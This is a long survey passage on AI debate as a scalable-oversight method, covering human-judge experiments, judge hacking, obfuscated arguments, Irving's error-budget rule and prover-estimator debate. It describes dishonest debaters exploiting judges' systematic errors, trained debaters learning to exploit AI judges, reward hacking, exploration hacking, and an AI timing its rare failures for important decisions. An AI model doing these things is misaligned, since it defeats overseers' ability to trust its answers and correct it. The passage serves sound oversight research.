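Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be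 wrong.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show whether this helps. In the newer data, the experiments that divided the work may differ from the others in ways that explain their better results.

Dividing a task also doesn't guarantee that people do much of it. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, Gemini had already answered 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

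## Debate between AIs before a human judge

An AI assistant that makes a mistake is unlikely to point it out to the judge. Debate adds a second AI that argues for a different answer and can win by exposing the first one's mistakes. Proponents hope that people can judge such an argument even when they could not have answered the question themselves.

### The protocol and its premise

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate*. It works like this:

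1. Two AIs, usually copies of one model, receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can see everything said so far.
3. After a fixed number of turns, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Training rewards the AI that wins the debate, so one AI's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is whether a company lost money last year, and the judge has no time to read its 300 pages of accounts. The honest debater says it did, because its foreign branch lost £4.2 million while the rest of the company earned only £3 million. The opponent has to dispute one of these figures. If it claims the branch made money, the honest debater cites a line on page 212, and the judge checks it.

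Debate relies on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one false claim. If the premise holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training AIs to win debates should make them honest. But a refutation works only if the judge recognises it, so the premise also depends on the judge.

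Accountants often print losses in brackets. A judge who doesn't know this takes a loss written as "(4.2)" for a profit, and a dishonest debater can win by steering the argument to that figure. The honest debater can explain the convention, but the opponent can reply that the brackets only mean "in millions". The judge then has to choose between two claims about accounting without knowing enough accounting to tell which is true.

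A judge's systematic errors can affect a debate far more than random errors at the same rate. Suppose the case for the true answer rests on three reasons, each of those on three more, and so on for five levels, which makes 243 basic facts. The opponent chooses one fact to contest, and the judge checks only that one. If the judge errs at random on 1% of facts, the opponent can't predict where and wins about 1% of the time. If the judge is reliably wrong about a particular 1% of facts and the opponent knows which, the opponent wins whenever the case contains at least one of them. If those facts are scattered at random, the opponent's chance of winning is 1 − 0.99^243, or about 91%.

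Researchers call this judge hacking. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse it in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* and suggest that juries of varied judges might reduce it.

### Shifting meanings and obfuscated arguments

At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano had people play the debaters to look for weaknesses in debate. *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* and *Debate Update* (both 2020) describe two failures.

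The first was ambiguity. A dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. In the accounts example, it might say that the branch's "result" was positive. When its opponent attacks this, it says it meant the result before interest and tax, but later it uses the statement as if it had meant the final profit. The judge may not notice the change.

Their remedy was cross-examination. The organisers can save a copy of each AI debater as it was when it made a statement, and the opponent can then ask that copy what "result" meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient. If its answer conflicts with the debater's later claims, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

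The second failure is the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps that leads to a false conclusion. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but can't find the error. Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem because the dishonest debater may not be able to find the error either.

Suppose the argument has 200 steps, and the honest debater thinks each one has a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The honest debater is therefore justified in rejecting the conclusion while believing each step. But the judge decides the debate by examining one step, which will almost certainly hold up, so the dishonest debater wins even though the judge has made no mistake.

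Telling judges to reject any long argument they can't check would make true conclusions lose too, because a sound 200-step argument looks the same to them as a flawed one. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, was designed to address this problem.

### Judges who could not see the text

In the first experiments with human judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

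The debates used questions from QuALITY, the reading test also used in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, a single person argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges.

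After each round, judges stated how likely they thought each answer was. Their score at the end was:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. After two extra rounds, a judge who assigned a probability of 90% to the right answer scored −0.25, while one who assigned it 10% scored −3.42. The scoring therefore penalized both overconfidence and prolonging the debate.

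| Who argued | Judges' accuracy in debate | Judges' accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04). But the researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then, which may have affected the difference. Human debate was also the only condition in which judges averaged better than the −1 they would have got by stating 50% at the start and stopping.

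With GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no advantage over consultancy, apparently because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Irving and Askell had worried that debate would look good in experiments because people lied badly, but here GPT-4's poor lying seems to have made consultancy look good instead.

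*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that people judged answers more accurately after a debate between AIs than after a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

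Judges chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts and the judges' explanations. The table shows the percentage of these verdicts that had each of the main causes. A verdict could have more than one cause.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 74% | – |
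| Side arguing for the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Side arguing for the right answer didn't respond properly to its opponent | – | 26% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge trusted a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 3% | 5% |

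In consultancy, judges failed mostly because nobody showed them what the consultant had left out. In debate, the honest side had the evidence but often failed to use it. More skilled debaters might correct this, but the dishonest side would also be more skilled.

The 5% figure for mistaken intuitions is weak evidence that the judges' own biases mattered little, because the researchers relied partly on the judges' explanations, and people often don't know what swayed them. When Michael and colleagues classified the errors in their human debates, they attributed 29% to a false intuition. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer a lie.

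Pooling the judges' verdicts gives better evidence that they didn't share most of these errors. Several people judged each question, and when Khan and colleagues combined their verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But the improvement might also come from combining good and bad performances by the debaters, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

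Much of the gain may depend on the verified quotations. In a survey, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on these. AI judges were less accurate when they saw only arguments, and more accurate when they saw only quotations. Khan and colleagues note that a debater who didn't have to quote could invent a different story. The results for quotations also fit Jain and colleagues' finding that raters did best when they saw an AI's evidence but not its verdict.

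Given the story, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, more than people did after a debate, so accepting its answers would have worked better still. But debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the AI will give its honest answer, and this experiment imitated those cases by instructing a model to argue for the wrong answer.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Judges in these experiments were unlikely to have strong opinions about the plots of stories they hadn't read, so the results can't show whether debate works on people who already lean towards an answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite scientific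 sources.

People with mainstream views could still answer incorrectly. For example, someone who believes that masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
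| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The paper emphasises that debate's advantage over consultancy was greater among mainstream judges, at about 15 points, but half of that gap arose because consultancy made those judges worse. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point difference between debate and consultancy wasn't statistically significant.

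Consultancy did badly because judges tended to believe the consultant. Calculating from the published counts, judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of about −0.66, so they leaned toward accepting the consultant's answer and were not very good at telling whether it was right. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Judges who began with a wrong answer were about equally likely to correct it in both protocols.

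Debate also helped judges gauge how far to trust their own verdicts, though they remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

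These results come from 896 sessions but only 68 people. Several of the study's tests treat sessions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Most participants had also already heard a lot of argument about the subject.

### The rise from 41% to 58%

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger improvement on less familiar subjects. The paper, accepted at the NeurIPS conference, covers five experiments with 507 people. Each person read or took part in one exchange about a scientific or technological achievement, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft.

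Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research before concluding that such flights weren't viable. Next, they either watched two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the specific statements for three rounds or questioned a single copy that argued for one of them. Most then chose between the specific statements again. The researchers tried to have equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs in each experiment.

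The table shows the four experiments that asked the same specific question twice. In the last two, participants read a debate and answered before discussing it with others.

| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
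| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the paper's main result and was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028), but the rises in the other two debate experiments were not. A fifth experiment asked a different specific question after the debate, and 58.4% answered it correctly. The researchers think this suggests people had learned something about the wider topic, but the result could easily have occurred by chance.

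The debate-only group began almost nine points below chance, mainly because its members with wrong general beliefs did unusually badly. Only 20% of them chose the right specific statement at first, compared with 30% to 38% of such people in the other four experiments. A group that does badly through bad luck will tend to do better the second time without any help, an effect called regression to the mean.

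Regression to the mean might explain four to seven percentage points of the 16-point gain, but probably not all of it. Of the 92 people, 54 began with the wrong answer, and 23 changed their answers. If those 23 had been a random selection from the group, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, for a net gain of about four points. Under the harsher assumption that everyone answered afresh, at the 48.5% average for human judges before any exchange, accuracy would have risen by about seven points.

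The three debate experiments together give a better estimate. Their 324 participants' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). They started close to chance, so regression to the mean can explain little of the gain. The interval is a little too narrow because many participants read debates on the same topics. No group answered twice without reading a debate in between, so part of the gain might come from a second chance to think.

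Whether debate beat consultancy is much less clear. The final accuracies were 57.6% and 48.8%. That difference of about nine points has a 95% interval from −6 to 24 and a p-value of about 0.25, so it isn't statistically significant. Since the groups started at different levels, it may be fairer to look separately at people who began right and people who began wrong:

| Starting answer | Right after debate only | Right after consultancy |
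|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

At these rates, two groups that each started at 50% would finish at 62% with debate and 49% with consultancy. The interval for this 14-point difference runs from about 0 to 27, so the difference is barely significant. The groups also came from separate experiments, which paid an average of £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, and they may have differed in other ways.

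Compared with consultancy, debate helped people keep right answers but not correct wrong ones, despite the paper's title. Rahman and colleagues found much the same. Debate probably did better because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time and nobody contradicted it. If the consultant had argued for the answer it would have given on its own, as in open consultancy, it would have misled far fewer people.

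In all ten topics, the true general statement is that the achievement is real or that scientists are making progress, and the false one is the opposite. A judge who became more willing to believe in new technology would therefore score higher without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Adding some achievements that nobody has managed yet would help to distinguish better judgment from a greater willingness to believe.

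Experts did not check the statements either. A well-informed judge might dispute the statement, counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs.

Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy from voting. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer, which was right for 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, a gain of two groups.

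The researchers formed the groups afterwards, largely from participants already counted in the table, and calculated the majority votes from their individual answers. The result therefore isn't independent evidence for debate. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, so taking the majority added roughly what we would expect. It also lowered the starting accuracy, which was already below half.

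Voting didn't remove the shared error either. After the debate, the majority was right in 83% of cases when most of a group's members held the right general belief, and in 42% when most held the wrong one. The 127 people who talked to each other were more confident afterward but no more accurate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

### AI models as judges

Researchers can test far more debates when an AI model stands in for the human judge. In the study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges without access to the story were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. Accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that training AIs to win debates could make them more truthful.

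The results are less encouraging when the judge has the same information as the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) that debate in this setting didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

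Results for the AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were also mixed. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall wasn't quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges began with far more knowledge than the human participants, so debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it.

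Some AI judges were swayed by the order of the arguments, which a debater could easily exploit. In debates that were identical apart from their order, Llama, a small model from Meta, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

Debaters can discover such weaknesses during training. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the detective-story debates, by contrast, the models used manipulative styles because the researchers had asked them to.

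In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Carro and colleagues call the study the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. If an opponent is rewarded for exposing a trick, the trick should earn less reward, as long as the judge understands what the opponent has exposed.

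Both training studies used AI judges, whose weaknesses may differ from people's. A debater that has learned to exploit Llama's preference for the first argument might gain nothing from it with a human judge. Training might also teach a debater tactics that mislead most people but not the AI judge. To test for these differences, researchers would have to show human judges debates from before and after training, on questions with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did for RLHF.

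## Letting a debater block questions that humans may get wrong

In the accounts example, a judge who reads the bracketed loss "(4.2)" as a profit will do so every time, so a dishonest debater can rely on the mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule that lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Nobody has to know beforehand which questions those should be.

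### Assuming that people err on few questions

The theory of debate starts from a procedure, M, that would settle a question reliably but takes too much work to carry out in full. M typically splits the question into parts and keeps splitting them until each is simple enough for a person to answer. Debate avoids most of this work because the AIs argue about which part to examine, and the person answers only the small question that the argument ends on.

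The theory treats that person as a human oracle, H, which answers questions. Its answers to the same question may vary, since people aren't consistent. For debate to be safe, M has to give safe results with the answers H actually gives. M can deal with random errors by asking a question several times. If H is reliably wrong about a question, M has to reach its result through other questions, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement.

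He therefore starts with a weaker procedure, which would be safe if people made no errors or only random ones, and adds an assumption about people:

*H is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ.*

Here ε is the error budget and μ is the reference distribution, which gives the probability of each question. The errors can occur on any question. Developers can deal with errors they already know about in other ways, for example by teaching the judges what brackets mean. Irving wanted a plausible assumption that experiments can check and theorists can use in proofs, so he sees choosing it as a job for both cognitive science and theory.

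### Bob's rejection rule

In Irving's version of debate, an AI called Alice defends a claim and an AI called Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a classifier R that marks the questions he rejects. When the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace H's answer with any answer he likes. But R can mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, meaning that M would reject it if every question got the right answer. She can then win only through questions in E, the set of all questions that H gets wrong. By assumption, E makes up at most a share ε of μ, so Bob may mark exactly E and give the right answer to each question in it. Every answer in the debate is then right, so Alice loses whichever argument she chooses.

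The proof assumes that Bob knows where people make mistakes and what the right answers are. Irving states the result for debaters with unlimited computing power.

Bob can also attack true claims by marking questions that H gets right and giving false answers to them. Alice can therefore win only if she has an argument that survives any set of changes within the budget. If Bob wins, the claim may be false, or it may be true but lack a robust argument.

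UK AISI's alignment team suggested that a protocol should report uncertainty when an ε-share of errors could flip the answer. One way to check would be to debate both the claim and its opposite. If only one wins, it is the better supported. If both lose, neither has a robust argument. If both win, one of the winning claims must be false, so either people err on more than a share ε of the questions or Bob played badly. This could detect a budget that is too small without an answer key, though finding no such contradictions wouldn't prove that the budget is large enough.

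### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose μ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may change ten answers. If Alice's argument depends on one answer, Bob changes it and wins. That is the right result even if H answered that question correctly, because H may be wrong about ten questions and nobody knows whether this is one of them.

Now suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 25 separate answers support it, and all 25 do. Bob has to change 13 answers but can change only 10, so 15 still support her claim and Alice wins. The table shows how the result depends on her margin and on how much of μ her questions make up.

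| Answers supporting Alice | Share of μ per question | Changes Bob needs | Changes Bob can make | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | Bob |
| 25 of 25 | 0.1% | 13 | 10 | Alice |
| 18 of 25 | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | Bob |
| 66 of 99 | 0.1% | 17 | 10 | Alice |
| 25 of 25 | 0.01% | 13 | 25 | Bob |

The same unanimous argument fails in the last row because each question is a tenth as likely. The 25 questions together make up only 0.25% of μ, so Bob can change every one of them.

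Whenever the questions in an argument make up less than a share ε of μ, Bob can rewrite the whole argument. If μ contained a million equally likely questions, a budget of 1% would let him change 10,000 answers, and Alice would need a unanimous majority of at least 20,001. That size is plausible in itself, since nobody carries M out in full, and splitting a claim into three parts ten times over gives 59,049 small questions. But those questions would also have to make up more than 2% of μ, and one company's accounts will make up far less than that in a distribution that covers every subject.

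The answers also have to be separate. If 25 papers support a drug but all use the same dataset, Alice's case may rest on one answer about whether that dataset is sound. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of UK AISI's research agenda, warns that an AI might provide many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. Bob's rule would expose this weakness if M asks about the dataset once and uses the answer for all 25 papers. If M asks only whether each paper is sound, the rule would treat the answers as separate.

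### Which questions to count

Irving considers two kinds of reference distribution. The natural distribution might be the questions people normally receive, while the induced distribution is the questions human judges receive once the debaters have learned to play well. He expects the two to be very different.

Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters draw half their questions from that 1%. People will then be wrong half the time in debates, so their low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make an unmodified debate safe.

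If developers measure both human errors and Bob's rejection limit against the natural distribution of questions, Bob can still reject every question that people get wrong. But the questions debaters ask are so rare in ordinary life that he may also be able to reject nearly all of them, in which case most true claims would lose along with the false ones.

If developers use the induced distribution instead, Bob's limit applies to the questions that come up in debates. Developers can also measure this distribution by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But they have to assume that people rarely err on questions chosen by skilled opponents. In the example, people err on half of those questions, so a 1% budget would protect against almost none of the errors. The distribution may also shift when developers retrain the debaters under a new limit, which would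 require them to measure people's errors again.

The most dangerous mistake would be to measure people's errors on ordinary questions and then apply the resulting ε to the questions in debates, because Bob's limit would then be far too small even though it looked generous.

Developers could also use a separate distribution for each claim, containing only the questions in the argument about it. This would stop Bob from rewriting a whole argument just because its subject is obscure. But developers would then have to assume that people answer 99% of the questions correctly for every claim, which could easily be false for a claim about accounts full of bracketed losses.

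### Using a saved copy of Bob as the classifier

Bob can't write R out as a list. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible questions of just 300 bits, and R has to say whether he rejects each one. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, in which an earlier saved copy of a debater answers questions:

1. Alice and Bob receive the claim they will debate.
2. The organisers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff. They can ask Cliff whether to reject any question, and they restore the saved state each time so that one reply can't affect the next.
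3. They draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever a question goes to a person and Cliff rejects it, Bob can set the answer.

Alice and Bob both know how Cliff will respond, so Alice can try to avoid the questions he rejects. This may help her defend a true claim, but not a false one if Cliff rejects everything in E. Suppose any one of 11 separate answers would prove her claim. In the example with 1,000 questions, Cliff can reject only ten, so she can use the eleventh. This is safe because H would have to be wrong about all 11 answers for them to support a false claim.

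The check in step 3 can only estimate how often Cliff rejects questions. Suppose the organisers want to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. They need about this many questions:

n = [1.645 × (√(0.01 × 0.99) + √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 1,550

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. In a sample of 1,550 questions, the organisers would expect about 16 rejections at a rate of 1% and 31 at a rate of 2%, and would set the threshold at about 22. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 15,700 questions. These questions take no human time because only Cliff has to respond. If the organisers miss an excessive rejection rate, Bob can defeat more true claims, but the extra rejections don't help false claims win.

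Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, a more basic difficulty that Irving did not solve. The organisers save him before the debate, so he knows the claim but not the argument Alice will make. His policy must cover people's errors on every line of argument she might choose, from bookkeeping to exchange rates, and still stay within the budget.

It might be easier to build Cliff bit by bit as the debate moves from larger questions to smaller ones. The organisers would then have to divide the budget among the branches, but the same question can come up in more than one branch. If two branches each get half of the budget and both depend on what the brackets mean, it is unclear which half the rejection of that question should count against. If the question is rejected in one branch but not the other, it could have two answers in one debate. Irving wrote that he wasn't sure how to fix this.

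Bob's computing power is also limited in practice, so he can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. "Every question about a bracketed figure" is such a set, but the questions affected by a thousand unrelated misconceptions may not be. Irving's intuition was that theorists could still prove something useful about debaters with limited computing power, though he said so "not with confidence".

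### Programs that correct their own errors

Irving would like M to avoid an error by asking a different question, and some computer programs can do this. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on a few unknown inputs, without finding or repairing the fault.

Suppose a program should multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep the last three digits. It is wrong on ten of the 1,000 inputs, including 123. Call the correct function f. Since f is linear, this equation holds for every number r:

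f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

All sums and differences wrap around after 999. To find f(123), we pick a random r, say 400, and run the program on 123 + 400 = 523 and on 400. It returns 661 and 800. The difference is −139, which wraps around to 861, the right answer.

Each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, so the program has at most a 1% chance of failing on each. The chance that it fails on at least one is therefore at most 2%, or 2ε in general. If we repeat this with three independent values of r and take the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 0.1%. The method has turned the program's systematic error on 123 into a random one.

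The method works because the answer to any particular question can be worked out from the answers to random ones, a property called random self-reducibility. Nobody knows how to do this with the questions people judge. For example, we can't add a random question to "Did the foreign branch lose money?", ask an accountant the combined question, and subtract the random part from the answer.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests a looser kind of redundancy, in which developers rephrase a question or ask several people and take the majority answer. But if everyone misreads the brackets in the accounts, rephrasing the question still leads to the same wrong figure.

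Chen and colleagues also construct proofs for oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, such as a linear function. They propose using these oracles to model databases. There is no evidence that human judgement has such a regular structure.

### Objections to the error budget

The AI researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions we want people to answer have no ground truth to check their answers against.

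Irving replied with two options. If developers know μ, they can sometimes pay for better answers, for example from teams of experts with plenty of time, and see how often these differ from the usual answers. They can also raise ε until the system stops making progress on some useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", but he expected developers to have to set many safety parameters this way.

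Comparing judges with expert teams reveals some errors but misses any that the experts share. If the experts' answers are right, a judge would have to answer about 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake before we could be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 1%. Error rates in earlier studies suggest that few judges would pass. Even the olympiad-level mathematicians who graded AI proofs had an estimated error rate of about 5%, not counting shared mistakes.

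With Irving's other option, safety depends on luck. If people are wrong about 3% of questions and the system becomes useless when ε reaches 2%, developers will set ε below 2%, and the proof will no longer guarantee safety. They would not be able to tell from the system's performance that ε was below the human error rate.

Wei Dai's other objection was an analogy with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop. No method can do this for every program. Wei Dai imagined replacing H with an oracle that always knows the answer, and taking μ to be a uniform distribution over programs. Alice claims that a particular program stops. Unless she can prove this herself, she has to rely on the oracle's answers about that program and related ones. Those programs are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can rewrite all the answers she needs, and Alice loses even though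 her claim is true and the oracle never errs.

Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving replied only about ε. But the analogy illustrates the problem in the last row of the table above. If μ covers a vast range of questions, Bob can rewrite any argument about a narrow subject. A medical claim may have many more separate lines of evidence than a claim about one program, but that helps Alice only if the evidence makes up a large enough share of μ.

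Wei Dai also asked whether Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the claim, which he does in the version with Cliff. If Bob had to choose one classifier for all claims, he couldn't aim it at Alice's subject, but he could still mark E, which doesn't depend on the claim. However, Bob is rewarded for winning debates, and he might win more often by marking questions that many true claims depend on. If he did, some false claims would get through.

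Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that a single share of wrong answers is too simple a model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and the difficulty of a task depends on who is doing it. He noted that some of these causes produce mostly random errors, whereas manipulation can produce very predictable ones. A more detailed model could let developers give Bob a larger budget for the questions people are most likely to get wrong. But Irving's assumption has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know why people err, and a more detailed model could be wrong in more ways.

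### The place of the rule in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues at AISI sketched one for an AI trained by debate, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). According to UK AISI's outline, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the AIs to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the AIs play it well.
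- The AI's behaviour stays similar once people are using it.
- For safety, it is enough that the AI is correct most of the time.

Systematic human error threatens the claim that the game rewards correct answers. If judges reliably believe a falsehood, the best debater will tell it to them. Irving noted that both this safety case and Anthropic's research agenda identify such errors as a weak point of debate. His rule might fix this, but it also makes the claim about training harder to defend, because Bob now has to learn where people err as well as how to argue. An AI might also hold back its best moves during training so that they aren't reinforced, which AISI calls exploration hacking. If Bob hid how well it could spot human errors in this way, the judges would be left unprotected.

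Being correct most of the time is also not always enough. AISI points out that in the worst case, an advanced AI can choose when its rare failures happen. One wrong answer in a thousand may be acceptable in routine research advice, but not if the AI can save it for the most important decision.

### Prover-estimator debate

AISI built its safety case around a protocol that deals with obfuscated arguments, the long chains of plausible steps in which neither debater can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

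1. Alice states her answer and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probabilities of their answers.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, if Alice named the right direction, she gains the distance between Bob's probability and the person's answer. In earlier rounds, she gains by finding inconsistencies between Bob's estimates for a claim and for its parts.

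Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. After four rounds of splitting, there are 256 small claims, one of them false, and Bob gives each about a 99.6% chance. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, and the person will confirm it. But Bob's estimate was off by only 0.4 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing. Bob only has to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, whereas in ordinary debate he would have to find the false part to win.

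This caution could also defeat true claims, so an honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion still holds when a few parts are doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by stability. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if, for every δ, changing each part's answer with probability at most δ changes the conclusion with probability at most ρδ.

A claim might depend on whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, then to overturn the claim, errors must remove the support of at least a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If the errors are spread evenly, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to flip, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. If a claim instead needs all of its 100 steps to be right, a 1% chance of error at each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false, and ρ is 100.

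The protocol can defeat false claims without stability, but if Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses. The authors accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. The result holds on average over many questions, so a judge may still get an individual debate wrong.

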